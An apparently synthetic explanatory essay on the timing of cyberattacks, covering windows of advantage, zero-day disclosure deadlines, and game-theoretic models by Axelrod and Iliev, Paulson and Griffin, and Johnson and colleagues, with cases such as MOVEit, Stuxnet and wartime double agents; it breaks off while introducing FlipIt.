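# When attackers strike: timing, windows of advantage and races between rival attackers

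## What a window of advantage is and how its timing is modelled

A window of advantage is a period during which an attack would work, though the same attack would fail earlier or later. An army has one while it fields a weapon that its enemy cannot yet counter. Hackers have one while a flaw that only they know about remains unrepaired in software their targets use. Whoever holds the advantage must decide when to use it. An early strike may waste it on a target of little value, but a late one may fail because the window has closed. Scholars have studied this choice since the Cold War. Much of the evidence now comes from computer security, where investigators can often work out afterwards when an attacker first had a capability (a means of attack, such as code that exploits a particular flaw, known as an exploit) and how long the attacker held it back.

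### The life of a flaw

Companies use the program MOVEit Transfer to send files to one another. On 27 and 28 May 2023, a holiday weekend in the United States, the criminal group Clop used a flaw in the program to copy data from many organisations at once. Clop claimed hundreds of victims, and SC Media listed the BBC, British Airways and the government of Nova Scotia among those that reported losses. The program's maker, Progress Software, announced the flaw on 31 May.

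Clop had probably held the exploit for almost two years by then. For *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023), the investigation firm Kroll searched its clients' old server records and found the same kind of activity in July 2021, for about two hours in April 2022, and twice more in the fortnight before the mass attack. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.) Each time, somebody had been checking which organisations the exploit could reach. The 2021 tests looked manual and the 2022 tests automated, so Clop may have spent part of the delay preparing. But Kroll concluded that the MOVEit exploit was already complete by February 2023, when Clop ran a similar campaign against another file-transfer product, and that the group chose to run the two attacks one after the other.

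The MOVEit flaw was a zero-day until somebody told Progress about it. A zero-day is a software flaw, or an exploit for one, that is unknown to the software's maker. Published definitions vary slightly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review from Google's threat intelligence group, counts a flaw as a zero-day if somebody maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. It counts 90 for 2025. The research institute RAND defines the term by the lack of a public fix. The difference matters for the study of patience because Google's count leaves out flaws that their holders never use, even if they meet RAND's definition.

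If the holder waits, the window can close before they attack. A researcher may find the same flaw independently (known as rediscovery) and report it to the maker, or the maker may remove the faulty code in a routine update without knowing it was dangerous. Google has described a group that planned a wide-scale attack with a zero-day exploit, which Google believes was developed with AI. Google says its own discovery may have prevented the attack.

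An attacker's window can stay open even after defenders fix a similar flaw. In 2026 a suspected Chinese espionage group that Google tracks as Armory Castle knew of a flaw in vCenter, a Broadcom program for managing company servers. On 29 July Broadcom disclosed a different vCenter flaw of a similar kind. Help Net Security's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (2026) reports that the group used its tool in early September against a server whose owner had already fixed the July flaw. It also reports that the tool had a build date of 13 July, though its makers could have altered that date.

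A window can also stay open after the first attack, because somebody has to notice the attack, recognise that it used an unknown flaw and tell the maker. Broadcom released its patch for Armory Castle's flaw on 19 November, more than two months after the earliest known use. Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026) describes a far longer interval. Cisco announced that flaw, in a product that controls company networks, in February 2026, after an Australian government agency had reported it. Cisco's investigators then found evidence of attacks going back to 2023. Clop's mass attack, by contrast, came only four days before the public announcement. All these dates of first use are the earliest that anyone has found, and the true dates may be earlier.

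Public disclosure, the publication of a flaw's existence and often of its technical details, comes after notice. When a researcher finds the flaw before any victim does, the researcher usually tells the maker privately and sets a deadline. The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws. Under its *90+30 policy*, a maker had 90 days to produce a patch, and the team published details 30 days after the patch appeared, so a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. In November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team will now publish 90 days after its first report, whether or not a fix exists, and that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure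 Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic, an AI company whose models find flaws in other firms' software, has set deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest from January 2027, and keeps its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

An attacker who secretly holds the same flaw does not know that this countdown has started. The attacker learns of the rediscovery when a patch or an advisory comes out, and by then everybody else knows about the flaw too. Disclosure can therefore let new attackers use the flaw on the same day that it stops being secret. Some makers raised a similar worry with Project Zero, that a sudden switch to hard deadlines would give attackers unfixed flaws.

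Attackers also exploit flaws that already have a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure* describes another of the vCenter flaws that Broadcom disclosed on 29 July 2026. Broadcom had seen no attacks. The security firm Quirso saw the first compromised systems on 3 August, and by 5 August about 95% of the eventual 361 victim addresses had appeared. Quirso thought it more likely that the attacker had started from the advisory than that they had known of the flaw beforehand. Sometimes indiscriminate attacks follow soon after quiet ones. Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (2026) reports that suspected state groups had been using one flaw in Citrix's NetScaler network devices for some weeks before Citrix confirmed it and a second flaw on 27 September. Untargeted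 attacks using the second flaw began within days of researchers sharing its technical details, and investigators expected the same for the first.

A patch is a corrected version of faulty code, and it protects only those who have installed it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, says that many people use "patch gap" for the time between a fix's release and its installation by the user. Willis adds an earlier "upstream" gap, in which the firm that wrote a component has a fix ready but the firms that build the component into their own products have not yet passed it on. The patch lag is the whole period from the first notice of an attack or flaw to the repair of the exposed systems, during which an attack may still work against somebody.

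A window of advantage closes one machine at a time, when the owner installs the patch, disconnects the machine or otherwise blocks the attack. Rediscovery, notice and disclosure only prompt owners to act. Intruders who got in earlier may keep what they gained after the window closes, because patching does not remove them or cancel stolen passwords.

### Games of timing and the closing rate

In mathematics, a game is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. In a game of timing, the choice is when to act. The standard example is a duel in which two people walk towards each other, each carrying a pistol with one bullet. Each step makes a hit more likely. A duellist who fires early may miss and be left defenceless, but one who waits gives the opponent the chance to shoot first.

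Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, in *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments*, apply the idea to software flaws. Earlier theorists of computer security had relied heavily on a game called FlipIt, in which two players compete to control a resource and either can seize it at any moment, at a fixed cost and with certain success. Johnson and colleagues objected that real attackers need an opportunity, and that opportunities expire. The attacker in their model finds a flaw at time t and chooses how long to wait, written a. The defender chooses how much to spend on protection at each moment, written d. The expected gain from the flaw is then

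e^(−λa) × R / d(t + a)

where R is a constant that sets the size of losses relative to spending on protection. The second factor grows if the defender has relaxed by the time of the attack. The first is the chance that the flaw is still open after the wait, and it shrinks the longer the attacker delays.

Windows XP is an example. Microsoft announced in July 2011 that it would stop supporting the system in April 2014, after which its defences would weaken considerably. Security professionals guessed that attackers would save up flaws for that date. Anyone who did so risked Microsoft's staff or an outside researcher finding the flaw before then.

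Theorists predict what the players in such a game will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose that every holder of a Windows XP flaw plans to strike in May 2014, and that the owners of XP machines plan to spend least on protection that month. Given the attackers' plan, the owners would do better to move some of their spending into May, so these plans are not an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. It is also hard to reach for attackers who cannot see what defenders spend or who else holds the same flaw, so real behaviour may differ from it.

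The closing rate, λ (lambda), is the chance per unit of time that an open window closes. If the rate is constant, the chance that a window is still open after time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If λ is 0.1 per week, about 90% of windows are still open after one week, half after about seven weeks, and 14% after twenty. The average window lasts ten weeks. A constant rate also means that a window's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. A flaw that has stayed secret for a year is just as likely to stay secret for another week as one found yesterday.

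At that rate, a window would have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of staying open from Clop's first known test in July 2021 to the mass attack of May 2023. The MOVEit flaw's closing rate was presumably much lower, but we can't infer the typical rate from this one case, because a flaw that closes while its holder waits leaves no attack to investigate.

Johnson and colleagues justify the constant rate by arguing that defenders often repair unknown flaws only by chance, but they concede that there is little statistical evidence on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. The rate could also change. The disclosure of one flaw may lead researchers to look for others in the same program, and better tools may raise the rate for all programs at once. Project Zero and Anthropic both defend their shorter deadlines in this way. Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch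 deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, writes that a 90-day limit made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, and that it no longer believes this.

The model's λ also accounts only for windows closing while nobody attacks. An attack may reveal the flaw to defenders, so Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, use two probabilities that a capability will still work in the next period: Persistence if the attacker holds it back, and Stealth if the attacker uses it.

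### What different attackers stand to gain

Two attackers with the same exploit and the same closing rate may still attack on different days because their stakes (what an attacker gains by using the capability in the present situation) differ.

Criminals steal things to sell or to hold for ransom. Axelrod and Iliev treat the stakes for criminals as constant, since a stolen card number is worth about as much in one month as in the next. This simplifies the case of a group such as Clop, which struck on a holiday weekend and can extort more money when it reaches more victims before anyone reacts. Charrier and colleagues attribute nine of the zero-days of 2025 to groups that were certainly or probably after money.

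Intelligence services gain from staying inside a network because each further month of access brings more documents. If they are detected, they may lose both the access and the use of the flaw. Charrier and colleagues link at least ten of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups. They attribute even more to commercial surveillance vendors, firms that sell spying tools. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* gives the figure as 18 of the 42 cases in which Google could name a culprit. These vendors have their own reason to keep an exploit quiet, because they can sell it only while it works.

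For states at war or close to it, the stakes vary greatly over time. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. Sabotage that would be a nuisance in a calm year might decide a battle, and no government knows in advance when, or whether, the stakes will be that high.

Financial speculators usually attack a weakness that is publicly known. When a central bank has promised to hold its currency at a fixed exchange rate, a speculator can borrow the currency, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply if the bank gives up the fixed rate. The profit depends on how many other speculators do the same. A few sellers will pay interest on their loans and achieve nothing, but many selling together may exhaust the bank's reserves.

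Each of these attackers must decide when to use a capability that may vanish whether or not anyone uses it, knowing today's stakes but only guessing at tomorrow's. The decision changes when several attackers hold the same capability, as happened in July 2025. The criminal group UNC2165 was using a zero-day to spread malware, and Charrier and colleagues found evidence that other attackers, probably including a separate Russian group, were exploiting the same flaw in the same period. Any of them could have ended the window for the others by striking carelessly and alerting the software's maker, so each faced a race that it had to take into account if it knew it had rivals.

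## The case for holding back until the stakes are high

The timing problem is simplest for an attacker who has no rivals and whose target does nothing unusual. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied it with spies and codebreakers in mind. A government can surprise an enemy with a double agent, a cracked code, a new weapon or a sudden change of routine. Each use risks revealing the method to the enemy, who can then guard against it. A general who uses a cracked code to win a skirmish may not have it for the battle that decides the war. Axelrod's answer was to set a minimum level of stakes and save the method until an occasion reaches it.

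### Surprise in wartime

Axelrod drew on the account of John Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran Britain's double agents in the Second World War, spies who appeared to work for Germany but really worked for Britain. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, Britain captured all the German spies in the country and turned many of them. HistoryNet quotes the operation's aim as deceiving the enemy "on a big scale at the appropriate moment". For years nobody knew when that moment would come or what the deception would be, and the controllers had to keep the agents' reports believable in the meantime.

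Britain held back until the Allied invasion of France in June 1944. An agent codenamed Garbo reported, through sub-agents he had invented, that a huge American army was gathering in southern England. According to KTVZ's *The man who fooled Hitler*, a month after the landings in Normandy Hitler still thought they were a feint and refused his generals' requests to send everything there. The planners could not have counted on the deception still working after its greatest use. If the Germans had seen through Garbo in 1943, Britain would have gained very little from its years of restraint.

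Codebreakers faced the same choice more often. Any action based on Ultra, the British name for intelligence from decoded German messages, might lead the Germans to suspect that Britain could read their messages. In a book also called *Bodyguard of Lies*, Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Britain left Coventry exposed to a German air raid rather than put Ultra at risk. Axelrod notes that Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this, and the CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* found many errors of detail in the book, though it described the main outlines as accurate. Coventry is therefore poor evidence that governments will accept such losses to protect a secret.

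Axelrod illustrated the choice with a die game in which the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good enough roll. A player who accepts any roll wins $7 on average. Holding out for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the highest possible, but insisting on a six loses $3 on average. These figures fit a game that charges $3.50 per roll and pays $3 for each spot on the accepted roll. A six takes six rolls on average, so the player would pay $21 to win $18.

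Long periods of peace weaken the case for waiting. If a means of surprise has the same risk of exposure every year, and years pass between important events, it may be exposed before the next one. Axelrod credits William Harris with pointing out that the owner may then do better to use it in peacetime, for example to influence the other side's defence spending.

### A model for software flaws

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev adapted this argument to attacks on computers. They assume that the owner of a capability knows today's stakes and how often each level of stakes occurs, but cannot predict when each will occur next. They also assume that the owner can estimate the chance that the capability will still work in a year if the owner holds it back (Persistence, P), and the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it (Stealth, S). Both depend partly on the target, since a careful organisation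 installs patches sooner and notices more attacks.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and strikes in any year when the stakes, s, are at least that high. The value of the capability to its owner, V, is then

V = Pr(s≥T) [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)] wPV

Pr(s≥T) is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold. If they do, the owner strikes, gains G(T) on average, and has a working capability next year with probability S. If they do not, the owner gains nothing this year and has a working capability next year with probability P. The discount factor, w, reflects that people value a gain now more than the same gain later. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

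V appears on both sides because a capability that survives the year has the same prospects as before. Collecting the V terms gives

V = Pr(s≥T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T) w(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, a strike halves the capability's chance of lasting another year. With a threshold of 3, four of the six possible rolls are high enough to strike, so the chance of striking is 4/6, and the average gain from a strike is (3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 4.5. The top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3, and the bottom is (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52. The capability is therefore worth 3/0.52, or about 5.77.

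No other threshold does better, as the equation shows. A strike lowers the capability's chance of survival from P to S, which reduces the owner's expected future gains by w(P − S)V. Here that loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08. Stakes of 2 are slightly too low to make up for it, but stakes of 3 are high enough.

The table below gives V for five of the combinations that Axelrod and Iliev calculated.

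| Persistence | Stealth | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.85 | 3.72 | 3.41 | 2.89 | 2.16 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.36 | 7.02 | 7.50 | 7.69 | 7.33 | 5.71 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.85 | 4.14 | 4.29 | 4.20 | 3.74 | 2.60 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 9.46 | 9.39 | 8.82 | 7.69 | 5.91 | 3.39 | 1 |

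Persistence and Stealth both make a capability more valuable, but Persistence favors waiting, while Stealth favors using the capability sooner. In the first three rows, Stealth is half of Persistence, and the best threshold rises from 1 to 4 as Persistence rises, because an owner who is likely to have the capability next year can pass up a poor opportunity. In the last two rows, Persistence stays at 0.8 while Stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and the best threshold falls from 3 to 1, because an owner who can probably strike again has little reason to save the capability.

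None of these owners should wait very long. Even in the third row, where an unused capability would last for ever, the owner should strike in half of all years. Longer waits make sense only if a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think they do in international affairs. They suggest replacing the stakes on the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, the owner should then wait for the fourth face rather than the third.

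The effect is clearer if the sixth face pays 100 and the others still pay 1 to 5. The owner should then wait for a six, which makes the capability worth about 49, compared with 30 if the owner strikes every year. But in half of all cases the capability would stop working before a six came up, and the owner would never use it. The target would see no attacks and might conclude that it was safe. Axelrod and Iliev warn organisations not to judge how vulnerable they are by the attacks they see in calm times, because an attacker may be saving a better capability for a crisis.

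An attacker has no reason to wait if the stakes never change, because next year's opportunity will be no better than today's and the capability may have stopped working by then. The best policy is then to strike as soon as possible and continue for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev assume that card thieves face constant stakes, and think a terrorist group bent on causing harm might too.

Clop's long delay in using the MOVEit exploit does not fit this exception well. The model does not account for the time an attacker needs to prepare, or for a group that has two exploits and prefers to use them one at a time.

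Constant stakes can also discourage attacks, if the attacker has something to lose. Axelrod suggested in 1979 that negotiators could divide a military withdrawal into stages of roughly equal importance, so that no single stage would tempt either side to break the treaty by surprise. A government that cheats gives up the treaty's remaining benefits, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a card thief, who has no such agreement to protect.

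### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four events. The first is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. They treat the United States and Israel as the attackers. They judge the worm's Persistence to have been low because it relied on four zero-days, and its Stealth to have been high because it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's programme was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three judgements favour an immediate strike, which the attackers apparently carried out. The attack probably delayed Iran by about six months. Axelrod and Iliev add that the attackers may have given too little weight to the consequences of the worm's escape from the plant, which set a precedent for industrial sabotage and alerted the operators of similar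 equipment elsewhere.

The second case is an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco shortly after the discovery of Stuxnet. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. This low Stealth should have made Iran more patient. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the early strike to high stakes, because Iran's leaders presumably wanted to show that they were not passive. However, their evidence that the stakes were high is largely the early timing they are trying to explain.

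Chinese military espionage against American companies, which China denies, is puzzling for a different reason. The stakes were ordinary and many targets discovered the intrusions, yet China did not save its capabilities for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected to lose the capabilities soon anyway, or may have expected some targets to take years to notice. They do not establish which was true.

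The last case involves trade rather than computers. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later China halted its exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. China controlled 97% of world exports at the time, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others responded by investing in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China's hold on the market would have lasted for many more years if China had not used it, and that using it was bound to prompt countermeasures. High Persistence and low Stealth call for a very high threshold of stakes. Axelrod and Iliev doubt that the detention of one captain met it, and they conclude that China should have waited.

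These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes, Persistence and Stealth after they knew what each attacker had done. They could attribute an early strike to high stakes, high Stealth or low Persistence, and when none of these seemed to fit, they called the strike premature. It is hard to think of an attack date that would have counted against the model. All four attackers also struck, whereas a proper test would include capabilities that their owners held back, and outsiders seldom hear of those.

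Stephan Neuhaus of ETH Zurich went further and called the model useless in practice. He argued that nobody can estimate its parameters robustly, and he found no discussion of how much errors in them would matter. Replying to him on a mailing list, hallambaker (2014) said that the model concerns the best time to attack and predicts behaviour only if attackers choose optimally. Axelrod (2014), in *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, described the work as an effort to begin taking a small step towards understanding the strategy.

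The table above answers part of Neuhaus's objection. Suppose that the true values are 0.8 for Persistence and 0.4 for Stealth, but the owner believes that the capability will last forever unless used and so waits for a 4. This mistake reduces the capability's value from 5.77 to 5.43, or by about 6%. An owner who makes the opposite mistake and strikes every year loses about 5%. Errors about rare events, on which nobody has much data, are more serious. On the die where a six is worth 100, an owner who does not realise how much the six is worth and strikes every year loses nearly 40% of the capability's value.

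### Paulson and Griffin's alternative

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, accept that history gives some basis for estimating Persistence and Stealth. Their main complaint is that the stakes are too poorly defined to be of any use. They say politicians in a polarised country treat every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the model draws each year's stakes independently, as though a crisis this year had no bearing on next year. And they want an explicit term for losses, such as the diplomatic harm that followed when Germany discovered the bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev say that G(T) should take account of losses, but their worked examples include none.

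Axelrod's earlier work gives some support to the second objection. Axelrod proved that a threshold is the best rule in the 1979 model, but also showed that it is not always best in a broader class of models built on Markov processes, in which the current state affects the odds of each possible next state.

Paulson and Griffin do away with the threshold and look directly for the best date to strike, τ. The value of a weapon first used on that date is

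V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t { E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ)) }

where the sum runs over every period t after τ. The first term is the immediate gain, reduced by the discount factor and by the chance that the weapon has already stopped working. In each later period the attacker receives a further gain, G, if the weapon still works, and suffers a loss, L (a negative number), if it does not. E stands for the expected value.

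In the paper's first case, gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, so the attacker should strike at once or never. If the immediate gain and everything that follows add up to more than zero, waiting only reduces the total, and if they add up to less, no date makes the attack worthwhile. This matches Axelrod and Iliev's exception for constant stakes and is the paper's most useful result. Although the two models differ in many ways, both imply that an attacker should wait only if a better opportunity may come along.

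They then let the gain rise or fall at random by a fixed step in each period. They simulated 10,000 such sequences over ten periods, with P at 0.8 and S at 0.2. With steps of 5, the best date was typically the last one available. With steps of 50, it was usually near the start. Paulson and Griffin infer that attackers should strike earlier when future gains are more variable. But they found the best date by looking back over each completed sequence, whereas a real attacker has to choose without knowing future gains. Their own version of Stuxnet also contradicts this inference, because an immediate strike was always best with steps of 1 but only about 35% of the time with steps of 5.

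Paulson and Griffin also chose their own numbers for the other three cases. For Saudi Aramco, an immediate strike does better in their simulation if the initial gain is above 5.7, and a late one does better if it is below. They had criticised Axelrod and Iliev for making decisions depend on a threshold, but this result depends on one too. For Chinese espionage, cutting Persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 did not make early strikes any more attractive in the simulation, which casts doubt on the idea that China was hurrying to use capabilities it expected to lose. But in their simpler model, where gains and losses are constant, an immediate strike is better at any level of Persistence. For the rare-earth cutoff, they assumed an 80% chance that the gain would rise in each period, so it is unsurprising that they agreed China should have waited.

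Both models can account for the same four events, so the events give little reason to prefer either. Measurement also remains a problem, because Paulson and Griffin still need estimates of future gains and losses. They suggest, among other things, asking decision makers for a consensus, but these may be the same people who, by their account, think every situation is high-stakes.

### The missing opponents

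Axelrod and Iliev's model treats the target as passive. The target's vigilance affects Persistence and Stealth, but the model keeps both at the same level in a quiet year and in a war. A real government that expects an attack may install overdue patches, disconnect machines and watch its networks more closely, so the capability may be most likely to fail on the occasion the attacker has been waiting for. If so, the model overstates the value of patience.

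Double agents raise a similar question. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that when the stakes are high enough, people can come to feel they ought to trust nothing at all. Axelrod replied that even then they have to trust something, and he expected leaders to be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes are high. An opponent who is saving a surprise behaves predictably on minor occasions, which makes the prediction look reliable. Hitler's continued belief in a second landing supports Axelrod's view. An attacker holding a software flaw in reserve benefits less from the target's trust, because an administrator can install a patch without suspecting anyone.

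The model also has only one attacker. Axelrod and Iliev left to future research how two sides interact and what happens when more than two hold such capabilities. They do allow for other people finding the same flaw, and predict that a busier market in exploits would lower Persistence and lead to earlier attacks. But they treat such a discovery as chance, whereas a rival attacker who knows of the same flaw also has to decide when to strike, and may strike first.

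## The case for striking before the window closes

Axelrod and Iliev's patient attacker waits for an important occasion. Attackers also wait simply because they have not finished preparing. A criminal group with a new exploit may spend weeks finding out which companies run the faulty software. Each week adds targets to its list but also brings some chance that somebody will repair the flaw. At some point, the group risks losing more by preparing for another week than it would gain.

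### When to stop preparing

Let g(t) be what the attacker would gain from a strike at time t if the window were still open. With a constant closing rate λ, the chance that it is still open is e^(−λt), so the attacker can expect to gain

g(t)e^(−λt)

This expected gain changes at the rate [g′(t) − λg(t)]e^(−λt), where g′ is the speed at which g is growing. It rises for as long as g′ is greater than λg, and falls once g′ is smaller. The attacker should therefore strike when

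g′/g = λ

In words, the attacker should keep preparing until the percentage growth of the gain has slowed to the rate at which the window closes.

Suppose the group finds one new victim a week, so that g(t) = t and g′/g = 1/t. If λ is 0.1 per week, the best time to strike is week 10, when 1/t equals λ. The group then has ten victims on its list but only a 37% chance that the exploit still works, so its expected gain is 3.7 victims. The expected gain is 3.0 victims in week 5 and 2.7 in week 20, so waiting twice as long as the best time reduces the expected gain more than waiting half as long.

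The best date depends on how the gain grows. A group that already knows of four victims when it starts should strike in week 6, and one that knows of ten or more should strike at once. If the number of possible victims is limited, the search slows as the group runs out of new ones. A group that finds 10% of the remaining victims each week should strike after about seven weeks, when it has found half of them. If the gain instead grows by a steady 5% a week and λ is 0.1, the group should strike immediately. If it grows by 15% a week, the group should wait until that growth slows.

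The closing rate may also change, in which case the attacker should compare g′/g with the rate at that moment. Suppose λ is 0.1 for the first six weeks and then jumps to 0.5, perhaps because a new tool for finding flaws comes out. The group that finds one victim a week should now strike in week 6, just before the jump, rather than in week 10. Shorter disclosure deadlines that take effect on a published date, such as those Project Zero and Anthropic have set for 2027, might similarly bring some attacks forward.

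Attackers seldom know the closing rate, λ. Suppose the group thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2 per week. Its best plan is to strike in week 16, with an expected gain of 3.9 victims. Week 8 would be best if λ were known to be the average, 0.125, but here it yields only 3.5. Waiting longer is better because a window still open after eight weeks has a 77% chance of having the lower closing rate. Clop waited about 95 weeks between its first known test of the MOVEit exploit and the mass attack. If its gain grew steadily throughout and it had no other reason to wait, that delay would have been the best choice only if λ was about 0.01 per week.

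### A defender who expects the attack

The gain from an attack can also grow because the target becomes careless. A defender who foresees this has a reason to stay alert. Johnson and colleagues put such a defender into their model, which covers the whole life of a software product, from time 0 to time T. The attacker finds new flaws at a rate V(t). (This V is a rate of discovery and has nothing to do with the V that Axelrod and Iliev use for the value of a capability.) With a(t) again for the attacker's wait, d(t) for the defender's spending and R for the scale of losses, the attacker's total payoff is

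∫ V(t) e^(−λa(t)) R / d(t + a(t)) dt

The defender loses this amount and also pays ∫ d(t) dt for protection. Each side chooses its whole plan at the start without seeing the other's.

In any equilibrium, the attacker immediately uses a flaw available at the start of the product's life, time 0. If the attacker planned to hold it back, the defender would face no attacks at time 0, since nobody has older flaws to use, and would spend nothing on protection at that time. But an attack at time 0 would then meet no resistance, so the attacker would do better to strike than to wait. Waiting is also pointless at the end of the product's life, time T, because the game stops and a later attack earns nothing.

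The argument about the start extends to later periods if time passes in separate steps, such as months. Once the defender knows that the attacker will not save flaws from the first month, any attack in the second month must use a flaw found that month. If the attacker planned to save those flaws, the defender would spend nothing in the second month, and the attacker would again prefer to strike. The same reasoning applies to every later month, so if new flaws turn up every month, no equilibrium exists in which the attacker follows a fixed plan that includes waiting. The attacker may still wait at random, so that the defender can never be sure that a month is safe.

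Johnson and colleagues then work out when an attacker who never waits has no reason to start. If attacks come as soon as the attacker finds flaws, the defender wants to keep the sum of spending and losses, d + VR/d, as low as possible. Its derivative with respect to d is 1 − VR/d², which is zero when

d(t) = √(V(t)R)

The defender's spending on protection falls more slowly than the rate at which the attacker finds flaws, because spending depends on the square root of that rate. If the rate drops to a quarter of its old level, the defender halves spending.

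Now consider an attacker who has just found a flaw. Using it at once yields R/d(t), and saving it for a time a yields e^(−λa)R/d(t + a) on average. The attacker has no reason to wait if

d(t + a)/d(t) ≥ e^(−λa)

Replacing d with √(VR) and squaring both sides gives

V(t + a)/V(t) ≥ e^(−2λa)

If this holds for every t and every possible wait, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never stockpiles flaws. The condition is a version of the rule g′/g = λ. The attacker's gain grows as protection falls, but waiting doesn't help the attacker as long as protection falls more slowly than the window closes. Discovery can fall twice as fast as the window closes, because the defender responds only to the square root of discovery.

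If λ is 0.1 per week, for example, an equilibrium without stockpiling requires the discovery rate ten weeks from now to be at least 13.5% of today's. Suppose it will be 50%. The defender will then have cut spending to 71% of its present level, so a successful attack will gain 1.41 times as much as it would today. But the flaw has only a 37% chance of lasting that long, so the expected gain from waiting is about half of what the attacker could have today. If the discovery rate instead fell to 5% of today's, the defender would cut spending to 22%, and the expected gain from waiting would be about 1.6 times today's, so such an equilibrium would be impossible.

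If λ is zero, a stockpiled flaw never expires, so any fall in protection is worth waiting for. Johnson and colleagues say that the discovery rate must then be constant to prevent stockpiling, although their condition would also allow it to rise. In their main numerical example, λ is 0.3 per period and the discovery rate follows a bell curve that peaks in period 33. The attacker never waits, even though ten periods after the peak the discovery rate has fallen to 61% of its highest level and the defender's spending to 78%.

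The end of Microsoft's support for Windows XP is the kind of change that might persuade an attacker to wait. Suppose flaws closed at a rate λ of 0.1 per week. If the end of support doubled the gain from an attack, an attacker should have saved only flaws found in the last seven weeks before the deadline. If it multiplied the gain by ten, the attacker should have started saving 23 weeks before. A flaw the attacker already had when Microsoft announced the date, nearly three years ahead, would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting until April 2014. At a closing rate of 0.01 per week, its chance would have been about 24%, and a tenfold gain would have made it worth keeping. Security professionals who predicted stockpiling were therefore implicitly assuming that XP's flaws closed slowly.

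The model fits the XP case imperfectly because it keeps λ fixed. Once Microsoft stopped issuing patches, an outsider who found a flaw in XP could no longer get it repaired in the usual way, so λ must have fallen sharply. An attacker who reached April 2014 with a working exploit could have waited longer before using it.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the condition to find a repair rate high enough to discourage stockpiling, which would help a defender who fears a large wave of attacks on one date. In their model, a still higher rate would bring no further benefit, because an attacker who never waits uses every flaw before anyone can repair it. Real defenders gain more from quick repairs, since an attacker can use the same flaw against many victims over weeks. Johnson and colleagues also note that having several attackers would not change their results if each finds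 flaws and chooses dates independently. This leaves out attackers who know they hold the same flaw.

### Repeated and hidden takeovers

The attacker in that model gains from a single strike. A spy may have to break into the same network many times, because a defender who changes passwords or reinstalls the software can throw the spy out without knowing that anyone was there. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models such contests as a game, FlipIt, in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Players can seize control whenever they like, a feature that Johnson and colleagues later criticised. Neither player can see when the other has moved, and each player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the average amount spent on moves.

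Suppose both players move at regular intervals from random starting points, so neither can predict exactly when the other will move. The defender moves x times a week at a cost of C per move, and the attacker moves y times a week at a cost of K per move. Costs are measured in weeks of control, so a move with a cost of 1.5 costs as much as a week and a half of control is worth. Assume that the defender's moves cost less than the attacker's and that the defender moves at least as often.

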